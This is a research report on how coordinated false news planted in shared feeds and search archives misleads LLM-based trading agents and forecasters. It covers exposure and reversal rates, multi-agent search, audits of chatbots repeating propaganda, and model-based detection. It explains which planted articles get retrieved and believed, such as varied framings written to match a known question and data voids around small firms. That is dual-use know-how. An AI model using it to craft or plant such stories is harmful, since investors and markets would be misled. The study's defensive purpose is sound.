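# Manipulation of AI trading agents through coordinated disinformation in shared news sources

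## How trading agents use news, and what a campaign against them would be

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market data and text and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. During 2026, several American brokers began letting ordinary customers run trading agents on their own accounts. Many of these agents probably get their news from the same feeds, wires, websites, search indexes and data vendors, which this report calls shared sources. Coordinated disinformation means deliberately false reports that someone places in one or more sources as part of a single campaign. Such a campaign could mislead many agents at once, and their trades could then move a price.

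In a hypothetical case, a company makes industrial pumps, and a thousand of its small shareholders have each handed an account to an agent. One morning a site that resembles a trade newspaper falsely reports that a regulator has ordered the company to stop shipping its main product. A news feed that all thousand agents consult picks up the story. Some agents never see it because other items about the company rank above it, and some read it and hold. Several hundred sell within a few minutes. The price drops, and the agents that held now have the drop as an input. Nobody has broken into a computer, and every agent has followed its owner's instruction to trade on the news.

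### From a news item to an order

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the generic trading agent as a function. On each trading day it maps two inputs to a decision:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is a snapshot of the market: the opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume, and technical indicators computed from past prices and volumes. The second input, x, is text: news, social media posts, facts about the company's finances and sometimes an analyst's comment. In the output, α is the action (buy, sell or hold) and q is the number of shares. The last two terms are the prices at which the agent would take its profit or cut its loss. A working agent also needs to know what it already owns, since bad news about a stock calls for a sale only if the agent holds it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists open positions, buying power and live quotes among the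 data that the broker supplies, along with a tool for placing orders.

An outsider can easily write into the text input x, but has trouble writing into m, which comes from an exchange. Wang and Saxena note that trading programs typically scrape or summarise public posts into x without first checking their accuracy. Once summarised, a careful wire report and an anonymous post may look much alike to the model.

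Their own test agent is small, about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini. They defend this choice by arguing that designs that make many calls take minutes to reach each decision, by which time the news has lost its value. That argument is fair for fast trading, but it applies less well to a customer who connects a large general-purpose assistant and asks it to think about a portfolio once a day. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024.

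An automated forecaster is similar to a trading agent, but it returns a probability or a predicted price move and leaves the trade to someone or something else. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes several designs. In the simplest, the program turns the question into a search query and pulls a handful of passages from a news archive, a step called retrieval. It then gives the passages to the model, perhaps after condensing them, and the model makes one forecast.

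The stronger systems repeat this many times and combine the answers. In the AIA Forecaster, one of the top entries on a public forecasting benchmark called ForecastBench, ten agents each write their own queries, run up to six searches, read five passages per search and make a forecast. A supervising model then reads all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and runs up to three more searches. It replaces the average with its own forecast only when its confidence is high. For yes/no questions, a final correction pushes the probability away from 50%. A system from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, averages eight independent forecasts, with no supervisor. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both systems from published descriptions and replaced the live web with a fixed archive, so their versions are close copies of the products but may differ in details.

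On these figures, the ten AIA agents can read up to 300 passages for one question, including duplicates, while a single-retrieval forecaster reads five. Reading widely is a large part of why such a system performs well, but it also gives an obscure false article many more chances to be retrieved.

The most direct way to trade on a forecast is through a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. If the contract costs 55 cents and the forecaster gives the event a 70% chance, a bot that trades on the forecast buys the contract.

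### Who runs these systems

Three American retail brokers offer agents of some kind. The agents differ in whether a person sees the order before it goes out. This difference matters a good deal here, but lists of the agents tend to obscure it.

The company Public began rolling out AI agents on 31 March 2026, according to *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management* (Dharap, 2026). The customer describes a task in plain language, and the agent carries it out when the stated conditions arise. The company stresses in its announcement, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, that the agent does only what the customer has defined. An agent with the rule "sell if the price falls 5%" would respond to a false story only after other people's trades had moved the price.

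Interactive Brokers lets clients link an account to an outside assistant, which can study the portfolio and draft orders. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that the client must still approve every order. The broker soon added ChatGPT and Grok and extended the service to options and futures (FX News Group, *Interactive Brokers adds ChatGPT and Grok*). A false story can still do harm, but only if the client approves the order it leads to, and the client may be relying on the assistant's summary of the news.

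Robinhood comes closest to the invented case. It opened its service on 27 May 2026, with accounts it called "agentic" (Robinhood, 2026). The service uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent may read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate one. It also warns that an agent told to act without approval will trade without confirmation. One of its sample requests asks the agent to look at "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" for a stock. In September the company added agents inside its own app, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals there as on by default. The same page disclaims any supervision, monitoring or audit of the outside agents that customers connect, so customers can't assume that the broker checks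 what those agents read.

The sums are small so far. Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, or about one for every 400 of its 27.7 million customers. On the company's third-quarter earnings call in late October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said these accounts held over $250 million. That figure is a little uncertain because it comes from a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which gets some other numbers wrong. Robinhood (2026), in its operating data for October, reported $395.9 billion in total platform assets at the end of September, so agent accounts would hold about 0.06% of the total. If the number of accounts has not fallen since July, the average is under about $3,600 each. This fits what a Robinhood vice-president told Fortune (2026), that the first products were for early adopters who bring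 their own tools.

Some of the 70,000 accounts may rebalance on a schedule or do nothing, so the number of agents that read news could be smaller. How many customers have waived approval is not public. Wang and Saxena write of thousands of agents on the same feed with nearly identical policies. The account numbers make "thousands" plausible, but it is an assumption that people set up their agents with the same feed and similar policies.

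Professional firms are even harder to count. Hedge funds have used trading bots for years, and some institutions buy machine-readable news that scores how good or bad each item is for a company. Ekaterina Svetlova, who studies financial technology at the University of Twente, told Ma and Wong in *Financial markets are being subjected to misinformation* that older high-frequency programs followed clear rules set by humans, while newer ones are given a goal and learn how to reach it. Any figure for how much institutional money now follows a language model's reading of a story would be a guess. For prediction markets, Zhang and Stadie describe forecasting systems as widely deployed but give no number. Robinhood's customers traded 5.9 billion event contracts in October 2026, but that total doesn't separate trades by people from trades by programs.

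### False evidence and its neighbours

The story about the pump maker is a poisoned input, meaning false material that a model reads while it works. It gives the model false evidence but contains no commands. Wang and Saxena call the use of such evidence "information injection", and one of their examples is a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest. An agent instructed to trade on news should react to such a report if it is true, so the attack exploits what the agent is meant to do.

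Wang and Saxena also test forms of false evidence other than plainly invented facts: slanted commentary, one-sided selections of evidence, fake panels of technical indicators, and the same claim from several apparent sources. The fake panels imitate the market data in m but arrive as text in x. Repeating a claim across apparent sources best fits the term "coordinated", because each report seems to confirm the others, though one person may have written them all.

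Prompt injection, unlike disinformation, is text meant to give the model new instructions. For example, a web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that orders any AI system to drop its strategy and buy a certain stock. Defenders can look for such orders because a genuine news story has no reason to contain instructions to a trading program. This check doesn't work on a false story about a halted product, which differs from a genuine story only in being untrue.

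An attacker can also poison the training data, the text from which a developer builds the model. If someone fills the web with flattering articles about the pump maker and a developer trains a model on them, the model may favour the company regardless of the day's news. This attack is slow, and the attacker would find it hard to time its effect to a particular afternoon.

Spoofing misleads trading programs through orders, without using language. A trader enters large orders to buy the pump maker's shares, intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them. The orders appear in the order book, the exchange's list of waiting bids and offers, where other programs treat them as a sign of strong demand and bid the price up. The spoofer has to place these orders on the exchange, which requires a brokerage account and enough money to make them credible.

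### The attacker

From here on, this report assumes that the attacker can publish but can do nothing else to the system. Wang and Saxena's attacker posts text to public channels that feed the agent's news supply, such as social media, investor forums or dubious press-release wires. This attacker does not know the agent's prompt or model, and cannot alter its code or take over a major news agency, the way hackers did in 2013 when they posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Zhang and Stadie's attacker knows the forecasting question and which way to push the answer, publishes before the forecast date, and gets no feedback. Zhang and Stadie point out that commercial search indexes hold paid press releases and low-reputation outlets alongside the major publishers, so getting something into an archive is not difficult.

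Wang and Saxena also assume their attacker has no capital or broker access. Yet they count every changed decision as a success because an attacker could profit from it by betting on the fall beforehand, which requires an account and some money. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can do without these, but one who trades for profit leaves a record.

An attacker who controlled a trusted outlet would do better, so they regard results from such a weak attacker as a lower bound. The results may still overstate how well a real attack would work, because their tests add the false text directly to what the agent reads, and a real post would first have to reach the agent.

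### Five measures

This literature reports several percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose an automated forecaster answers 100 yes/no questions, and for each one an attacker has published an article that argues for "yes". The forecaster's search finds the article for 40 of the questions. Without the article, the forecaster would have leaned towards "no" on 30 of those 40, but it now leans towards "yes" on 18 of the 30. The table adds a trading agent and a news filter to this example.

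| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of runs in which the false article reaches the text the model reads | 40 of 100 runs: 40% |
| Reversal rate | Among forecasts that opposed the false article, the share that move to its side | 18 of 30 forecasts: 60% |
| Attack success rate | Share of trials in which planted text changes the agent's decision from its decision without that text | An agent that would have held sells in 7 of 10 trials: 70% |
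| False-positive rate | Share of genuine news that a defence wrongly blocks or flags | A filter blocks 30 of 200 true stories: 15% |
| Brier score | Average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not | A forecast of 30% for an event that did not happen: 0.09 |

The 60% applies only to forecasts made with the article in view. If the forecaster would have leaned towards "no" on 75 of all 100 questions, the end-to-end reversal rate is 18 in 75, or 24%, which is the exposure multiplied by the 60%. Zhang and Stadie measure both rates, the first by forcing the article into the model's context and the second by letting the system search for itself. The multiplication is only approximate in practice, because forecasters' answers vary somewhat between runs and a few forecasts would change sides even without a false article.

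Wang and Saxena run each attack ten times and count a run as a success if the agent's action or number of shares differs from its decision on clean input. An agent that buys 90 shares instead of 100 therefore counts the same as one that sells everything. The attack success rate measures how often the planted text changed the decision, but not how large the change was or whether it went the way the attacker wanted.

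A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a false article moves a forecast from 30% to 70%. The score worsens from 0.09 to 0.49 if the event does not happen, but improves from 0.49 to 0.09 if it does. A good average score therefore does not rule out tampering.

### The chain from story to price

After a story about the pump maker is published, the thousand agents that hold the company's shares retrieve the story through a feed or a search. Each agent's model changes its forecast for the company, and the agent trades on the new forecast if its limits and perhaps its owner allow it. Many agents place similar trades within a few minutes, and the price moves.

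With an exposure of 40% and an attack success rate of 70%, an average of 280 of the thousand agents would trade on the story. The number on any given day may be very different if all thousand depend on one feed, because they will tend to see the story together or miss it together. A 40% exposure could then mean 700 sell orders on two days in five and none on the rest. The effect of 700 small sell orders on the price depends on how heavily the stock trades and on whether anyone who knows the story is false is ready to buy.

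## How a false story gets from publication into an agent's reading

The false report about the pump maker starts as one page on one website. To reach an agent, it has to pass through a crawler (a program that collects web pages), a news feed or search index, the agent's own search, and often a filter that discards irrelevant articles. Someone could check the story at any of these steps, but usually nobody does. When a planted story doesn't reach an agent, it is usually because other articles ranked above it.

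### The supply line

Nobody checks a story before it appears on the attacker's own domain, and most social media posts also go up without review. Content farms, which produce cheap articles in bulk, have little reason to check anything. Press-release wires have more reason to check, because companies pay them to send announcements under the companies' own names to newsrooms, financial websites and data vendors. A wire therefore needs to confirm that the customer is the company named in the release.

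That check can fail. Zhang and Stadie cite a fraudulent press release, distributed through GlobeNewswire in September 2021, that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. They also cite a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, filed in 2015 through EDGAR, the American securities regulator's filing system. Avon's shares rose 20%. When an attacker gets a false story into an official channel, every source that copies from that channel repeats it.

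News sites and financial portals start reprinting wire stories and one another's articles as soon as they are published, often automatically, and rarely recheck them. One release can become dozens of pages with different addresses and mastheads, all based on the same text.

Crawlers then collect the pages. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, write that Common Crawl News (a free archive of news pages), GDELT (a database of world news) and commercial news services take in tens of thousands of domains with no vetting. They include no survey of the vendors' rules, and some paid services may be more selective, but their data support the claim for Common Crawl. They drew 17.4 million English articles by 10,600 publishers from it, all collected between June 2024 and September 2025. The stated publication dates run from 1995 to 2029, so the archive evidently stored whatever date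 each page supplied. The publisher's name can be just as unreliable, since whoever writes the page can fill it in. Lu and Zhang removed duplicates by web address, a common method that leaves two copies of a story in place if they are on different sites.

The agent or its search provider carries out the last steps. A search ranks articles by how well they match a query. Commercial search engines may also consider a site's reputation, but the searches in both forecasting studies ranked articles on their text alone. After the search, many systems have a model score each article for relevance and drop those with low scores. A false article can still score high, because the score measures how closely an article bears on the question.

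### Two experiments with planted articles

In September 2026, Lu and Zhang planted false articles in an archive of real news and counted how often automated forecasters found them. Zhang and Stadie did the same in November. The two experiments complement each other fairly well because one used a very large archive with small models and the other used small archives with recent models.

Lu and Zhang took 500 yes/no questions from ForecastBench whose answers were already known. Two thirds came from the prediction market Polymarket, and only 15% had resolved "yes". Their forecaster follows a widely used design. A model writes five search queries, and the program searches with these and the original question, then takes the 20 closest articles from the preceding 60 days. The model scores each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and summarises those that score high enough. It then makes five forecasts,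 and the program reports the median. To keep hindsight out, Lu and Zhang dated each article by when the crawler fetched it rather than by the date on the page. They used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those behind current commercial assistants. One of these models also wrote the false articles, usually five per question, each of 350 to 500 words.

Zhang and Stadie's 183 stock questions ask for a share's return over one or five days, sometimes after an economic event, or for the gap between two shares' returns. Another 308 questions come from prediction markets and cover sports, politics and economic releases. Each archive holds two weeks of real news from 2026, cut into roughly 2,900 to 4,500 passages of 220 words. The forecasters ran on five models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. For each question, a model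 outside this group wrote a wire-style report of an invented event, and one of the researchers reviewed every article they used. The articles for stock questions contain no prices or forecasts, so the forecaster has to infer how the event would affect the share price.

The tests covered five single-retrieval forecasters and versions of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system rebuilt for the study. Because the two rebuilt systems cost far more to run, they were tested on only 60 questions in the stock exposure tests, but on all 308 market questions.

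### What the relevance filter lets through

Lu and Zhang's search returned the planted article for 84% of the question-article pairs. The filter then gave planted articles an average relevance score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

A fabricated article can be more relevant to a forecaster's question than a real one. A reporter writes about what happened, and only part of the story may bear on the question. An attacker who knows the question can write an article entirely about it. For example, if the question is whether a company will become insolvent, the attacker can fabricate a report that its reserves are missing.

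A stricter filter raised the planted share of the evidence from about 41% to 74%. The looser version of the forecaster kept up to ten articles with a score of at least 4, and about 4.1 of the ten were planted. The stricter version kept up to five articles with a score of at least 5, and 3.7 of the five were planted. The stricter filter removed hardly any false articles but cut the room for genuine ones from about six to little more than one. The stricter version also forecast better when nobody had tampered with the news, partly because its instructions put more weight on how rarely such events happen, so a developer who tested only on clean news would have good reason to choose it.

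In one of Zhang and Stadie's forecasters, a model grades every retrieved passage and discards those it grades as incorrect. The planted article reached the forecast in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% for a similar search without grading. Both rates are too low for the comparison to show much, but there is no sign that the grading helped.

### Why single searches usually miss the article

All five single-retrieval forecasters missed the planted article in most runs. Dense retrieval, the simplest method, converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It found the article in 2% of runs. Having the model write three queries, or search in several steps, raised this only to 3% or 4%. The hybrid method also matches exact words and has a second model re-rank the best candidates. It found the article in 15% of runs,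 because both additions give a higher rank to an article about exactly the right company and event.

The hybrid figure varied with the news of the period, from 7% in the June archive to 29% in the July archive. The choice of forecasting model made no detectable difference.

These figures are far below Lu and Zhang's 84%, but the two teams measured somewhat different things. Lu and Zhang counted an article if it appeared among the 20 search results, while Zhang and Stadie counted it only if it was among the five passages the model finally read. Lu and Zhang's articles also argued for an answer more directly, and they came in eight editorial styles, such as a breaking report or an expert round table, which probably gave them more ways to match a query. Results for an agent that reads only the top five items in a feed are likely to be closer to those of Zhang and Stadie's single search, and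 results for one that browses widely are likely to be closer to 84%. Neither team tested a commercial trading agent.

Genuine news can keep a planted article from reaching an agent. On prediction-market questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, the planted article turned up in only 5% of runs, because the archive was full of real price reports that outranked it. By the same reasoning, a heavily covered company should be better protected than a small pump maker, although neither study compared companies by amount of coverage.

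### Why thorough search raises exposure

The two multi-agent systems found the planted article nearly every time. The table shows exposure by type of question, with the hybrid method as the single-search system. The hybrid method's rate on stocks is 17% here instead of 15% because the table includes only the 60 questions that all three systems answered.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
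|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| Grok system | 90% | 85% | 97% | 83% |

The AIA Forecaster's agents searched the same archive with the same hybrid method, so the difference comes from how much they searched. One agent might search for the pump maker's earnings, another for its regulator and a third for its competitors. An article about a halted product could rank high for any of these searches, and one high ranking is enough for an agent to find it.

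If each search had a 17% chance of finding the article, independently of the others, twelve searches would find it in about 89% of runs (1 − 0.83¹² ≈ 0.89). The ten AIA agents can run up to 60 searches between them, so their 88% is lower than independent searches would produce, presumably because many of their queries overlap and some articles are hard to find with any query.

The 88% figure includes every run in which at least one of the ten agents read the article. The supervising model read it in 78% of runs. An agent that found the article also read more other material, with about 22 passages in all, compared with five for a single search. The additional passages weaken the article's effect on the forecast but don't eliminate it.

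Publishing more copies of the article helped the attacker little. The hybrid search was exposed in 21% of runs with one article in the archive and in 28% with eight near-identical versions, which is well within the margin of error. The copies mostly competed for the same queries. Four reports that presented the same invented event as different kinds of story raised exposure from 25% to 59%, while four versions of the same kind of story left it at 25%. The varied reports repeated no more of the question's words than the original did, so they seem to have gained by matching different queries. This comparison used only 44 questions, but the gap is large.

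When thirty portals reprint a false release word for word, an agent may be hardly more likely to find it than if only the original existed, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary syndication. An agent is more likely to find the false story when a campaign's reports differ in substance.

Zhang and Stadie also tested genuine articles with a single altered fact. The hybrid search found these in 26% of runs, compared with 17% for wholly invented articles. The intervals overlap and the questions were different, so the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that the altered articles kept their original context and so matched the searches more closely.

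### How much of the damage comes from the article

A low exposure rate can sit alongside a rather high overall reversal rate. When the hybrid search found the planted article, 76% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it changed sides. When the search did not find it, 20% changed sides anyway. Many stock forecasts are close to zero, so simply running the model again can turn a small predicted rise into a small predicted fall. With an exposure of 15%, the overall reversal rate should be:

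0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.114 + 0.170 = 0.284

About 28% of opposing forecasts would reverse, but 17 of those 28 percentage points come from runs in which the model never saw the planted article. Without that article, about 20% would still reverse, so the attack adds only about 8 points.

Overall rates can hide large differences between systems. On the 60 shared stock questions, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts, but most of the single search's reversals were noise, while the article caused most of the AIA Forecaster's.

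Prediction-market questions are much less noisy, because fewer forecasts are near the dividing line. Only about 5% of opposing forecasts reversed when the search missed the article. If 28% of runs are exposed and 74% of opposing forecasts reverse once the model has read the article, the same calculation gives a total reversal rate of about 24%, of which less than 4 points are noise. A single planted article would therefore be a greater risk to a bot that bets on such questions than the similar totals suggest.

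### False stories on the live web

Neither team published its articles, since a live test would have meant putting fake news on the open web. A published story would take time to enter a search index, and a crawler might never collect it. Evidence on whether real search engines return false stories comes mostly from cases of political propaganda.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian stories. It had about 150 sites in early 2025 and produced nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It republished Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the German-language site's sources to Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana"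 chatbots de IA* gives figures from an executive of the ratings company NewsGuard that the network had 370 sites and published about six million articles in 2025.

Few people seem to read the network's articles. One site drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, and some researchers concluded that the articles were written for chatbots. In what is called "LLM grooming", the articles might enter a model's training data or turn up when a chatbot searches the web. Of these, only a web search could bring a new story to a trading agent within hours.

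In March 2025 NewsGuard reported the results of testing ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers disputed both the figure and the explanation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers blame data voids, which are topics on which reputable sources have published little or nothing, so searches return whatever else is available. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and mixing answers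 that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that leading prompts reflect how people use chatbots, since many users have already made up their minds.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user sees. For trading agents, however, the data-void explanation is hardly more comforting than the grooming one. An invented event at a small company is automatically a data void, because no reputable outlet has covered something that didn't happen. An attacker doesn't need millions of articles to fill it.

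Results from 2026 fit this reading, although their headline figures seem to conflict. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

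Much of this gap comes from the choice of topics. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of every story in the NPR test, whereas GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI also counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer casts doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on such claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

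Other audits found rates in between. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda group. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a January 2026 rate of just over 28% for ten false claims in the news. NewsGuard's rate that month for five Pravda stories was about half, as Pplware also reported. With so few claims in each test, a change from one round to the next is weak evidence that chatbots are getting better or worse.

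Whether an AI model repeats a false story also depends on the language of the question, probably because fact-checkers publish less in smaller languages. Reporters at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false rumour that a Danish student had died in an attack in Ukraine. Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

There is some evidence that live search itself raises the risk. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, from beSpacific, reports that the share of false claims in NewsGuard's general audit rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero as chatbots began searching the web for current events. The fall in refusals explains part of the increase, but among questions the chatbots answered, the rate still rose from about 26% to 35%.

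Chatbots in the NPR test failed less often than ordinary searches. A search counted as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Thorough searching can turn up a rebuttal, and one expert told NPR that the chatbot had found the only source debunking a conspiracy theory, which was Turkish. It can also turn up more unreliable sources. GDI found that Claude read more sources per answer than Mistral, including more high-risk Russian sites, though it drew on fewer of those sites in its answers.

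Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough once a story has spread. When GDI excluded 191 such sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers for which those sites appeared in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but one would expect this result if other sites had already picked up the claims.

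Trading agents are less able than the chatbots in these audits to check a new false story, but they are also less likely to see it. The audits mostly test stories that are days or months old, so fact-checkers have had time to publish rebuttals that a chatbot can find. An agent that reads about the pump maker ten minutes after publication has no rebuttal to find. But auditors put the false claim in the question, so the chatbot will almost certainly search for it. An agent that asks for the latest news about the pump maker will see the claim only if it ranks among the first few results.

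## How a false article changes a forecast

Once the model reads the false report about the pump maker, its forecast usually changes to match the report. Zhang and Stadie tested this by placing each false article above four genuine passages in the text a model read. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way when the model read only genuine news, 82% of those about stocks and 74% of those about prediction markets reversed.

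### One false article among five passages

In one example, the researchers' version of the Grok system predicted from genuine June 2026 news that Disney shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After the researchers added an invented report of a $2.5 billion regulatory fine to the archive, its eight forecasts averaged a fall of 2.4%. One of the eight still mentioned a successful film opening and favourable analysts but gave more weight to the fine and some other risks, which would have been sensible if the fine had been real.

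All the models they tested followed the articles most of the time:

| Model | Opposing stock forecasts reversed | Opposing market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not run |

The overall 82% for stocks combines results from GPT-5.6 and the two Flash models. Grok 4.20 looks unusually compliant on stocks, but it ran on fewer stock questions, and it was no worse than the others on prediction markets.

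On prediction markets, the subject of the question mattered more than the choice of model. False articles reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics and 83% about economic releases, but only 51% about sports. They also reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about whether a price would be above a certain level, so only low exposure protected those forecasts.

Some forecasts would have reversed even without the false article. When Zhang and Stadie ran a system twice on clean stock news, 17% of the forecasts that opposed the article's direction reversed between runs. For prediction markets, the figure was about 5%. Subtracting these from the reversal rates with the false article leaves roughly 65 points for stocks and 69 for prediction markets, so the article's own effect is about the same size in both.

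As a further control, they put a new genuine article in the same top position. It changed the decision (up, down or no trade) in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for a false article. The predicted return typically changed by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a false article. They conclude that the fabricated claim causes the effect, rather than the presence of a new document. That seems right, but their genuine articles were ordinary news, while the false ones reported large events invented to bear on the question. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine would probably have moved the Disney forecast just as much. The control is no evidence that false news changes forecasts more than true news of the same importance.

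Stating the conclusion outright in the false stock articles raised the share of changed decisions by only 7 points.

The multi-agent systems found nearly every planted article but were less affected by them. On the same questions and with the same three models, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts and the Grok system 60%, compared with 80% for single-retrieval systems. Most of the reduction happened inside each agent, which read more genuine news alongside the false article, and combining ten agents added little. A single-retrieval forecaster changed its decision in 60% of cases, one AIA agent in 39%, and the full AIA system in 34%. With Grok 4.20 as the model, the benefit disappeared and the two multi-agent systems reversed 96% and 93% of opposing forecasts, so developers can't assume that reading more news will reduce the effect of a false story.

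### More false articles

Lu and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, between one and ten false articles supporting "yes". With one article, 56% of the forecasts that had leaned "no" switched to leaning "yes". The share was 70% with three articles, 74% with five and 89% with ten. The average probability of "yes" rose by 13 percentage points with one article and 27 with ten, so the first article had about half the effect of all ten.

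Slanted content did not cause all of the movement in these figures. When Lu and Zhang reran the clean forecaster, about 12% of forecasts switched between "no" and "yes". When they gave it five balanced articles about the same topic, 30% of the forecasts that had leaned "no" switched to "yes". Subtracting that 30% reduces the effect of five slanted articles from 74% of forecasts to about 44%. They did not test one balanced article, so the 56% figure for one slanted article can't be corrected in the same way.

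Part of the control's effect comes from these small models' tendency to give higher forecasts when they are given documents. Their average forecast rose from 20% with no documents to 46% with three to five. The control may also not be fully neutral. The one balanced article that Lu and Zhang print, about the cryptocurrency company Tether, opens with subpoenas and a reserve shortfall of nearly a billion dollars. If the others were similar, subtracting their effect would understate the attack's effect.

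One article seems to be enough to change a more recent model's forecast. Zhang and Stadie took 83 questions on which the clean forecast was clearly opposed to the false article and large enough to trade on. One article reversed 76% of these forecasts. Three articles that presented the same invented event in different ways also reversed 76%. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model agents that search a simulated web. The agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the top ten results supported it, and at least 98% of the time when five or more did. Against models like these, publishing many articles helps a campaign mainly by making the search more likely to find one of them.

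Lu and Zhang also measured the damage to forecast quality. Their better forecaster had a Brier score of 0.184 on clean news. The score worsened to 0.372 with five articles that argued against each original forecast, and to 0.432 with five that argued for "yes" on every question. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. In the Tether case, the other version of the forecaster raised its probability that the company would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Tether did not become insolvent that year, so the score on that question worsened from 0.02 to 0.90.

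Articles that argued for "no" slightly improved the score, to 0.177. Since 85% of the questions resolved "no", an attacker who pushes every forecast towards "no" usually moves it towards the correct answer. The forecaster was also weak to begin with. Answering 15% every time would have scored better, at 0.127, and the market prices scored 0.074.

### Why models follow a story they cannot check

Researchers first studied this kind of problem in question answering, where a retrieved document may contradict a fact the model learned in training. According to Zhang and Stadie, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to follow the document over their memory if the document is coherent, and Su and colleagues (2026) found that the style and amount of the evidence affect how strongly models follow it.

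A forecaster is in a worse position because it has no memory to check the story against. A real product recall from last Tuesday and an invented one are equally new to it. Zhang and Stadie asked their five models, without letting them search, about roughly 20 dated events from each period of 2026 that they used for stock questions, and every model answered "unknown" to every event.

In a follow-up test, four models read each passage on its own, with the date, and judged whether it was fabricated. They flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68% of the genuine passages and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 20%.

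A flag from these models is therefore weak evidence that a passage is false. One passage in five was false in this test, and the models flagged on average about 191 of the 195 false passages and 356 of the 780 genuine ones. Only about 35% of the flagged passages were false. In an archive where one passage in a thousand is false, only about 0.2% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. Filtering out every flagged passage would also remove much of the forecaster's real news.

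The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was false. They picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. So the models can tell which passage looks most suspicious, but not how suspicious a passage has to look before it is probably false. A working forecaster is never told how many of its passages are false, because nobody knows.

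It is not clear how the forecasting models recognized the false articles. Language models wrote the articles, and a separate detector of machine-written text placed about a third of the stock articles outside the range of genuine news. If the forecasting models relied partly on style, a better writer could remove that clue.

The publisher's name made no difference in Lu and Zhang's experiment. Five articles raised the probability by about 21 points whether they were attributed to a major wire service, an obscure domain or an outlet common in the archive. None of the prompts they print includes an instruction to consider who published an article, so adding one might change the result.

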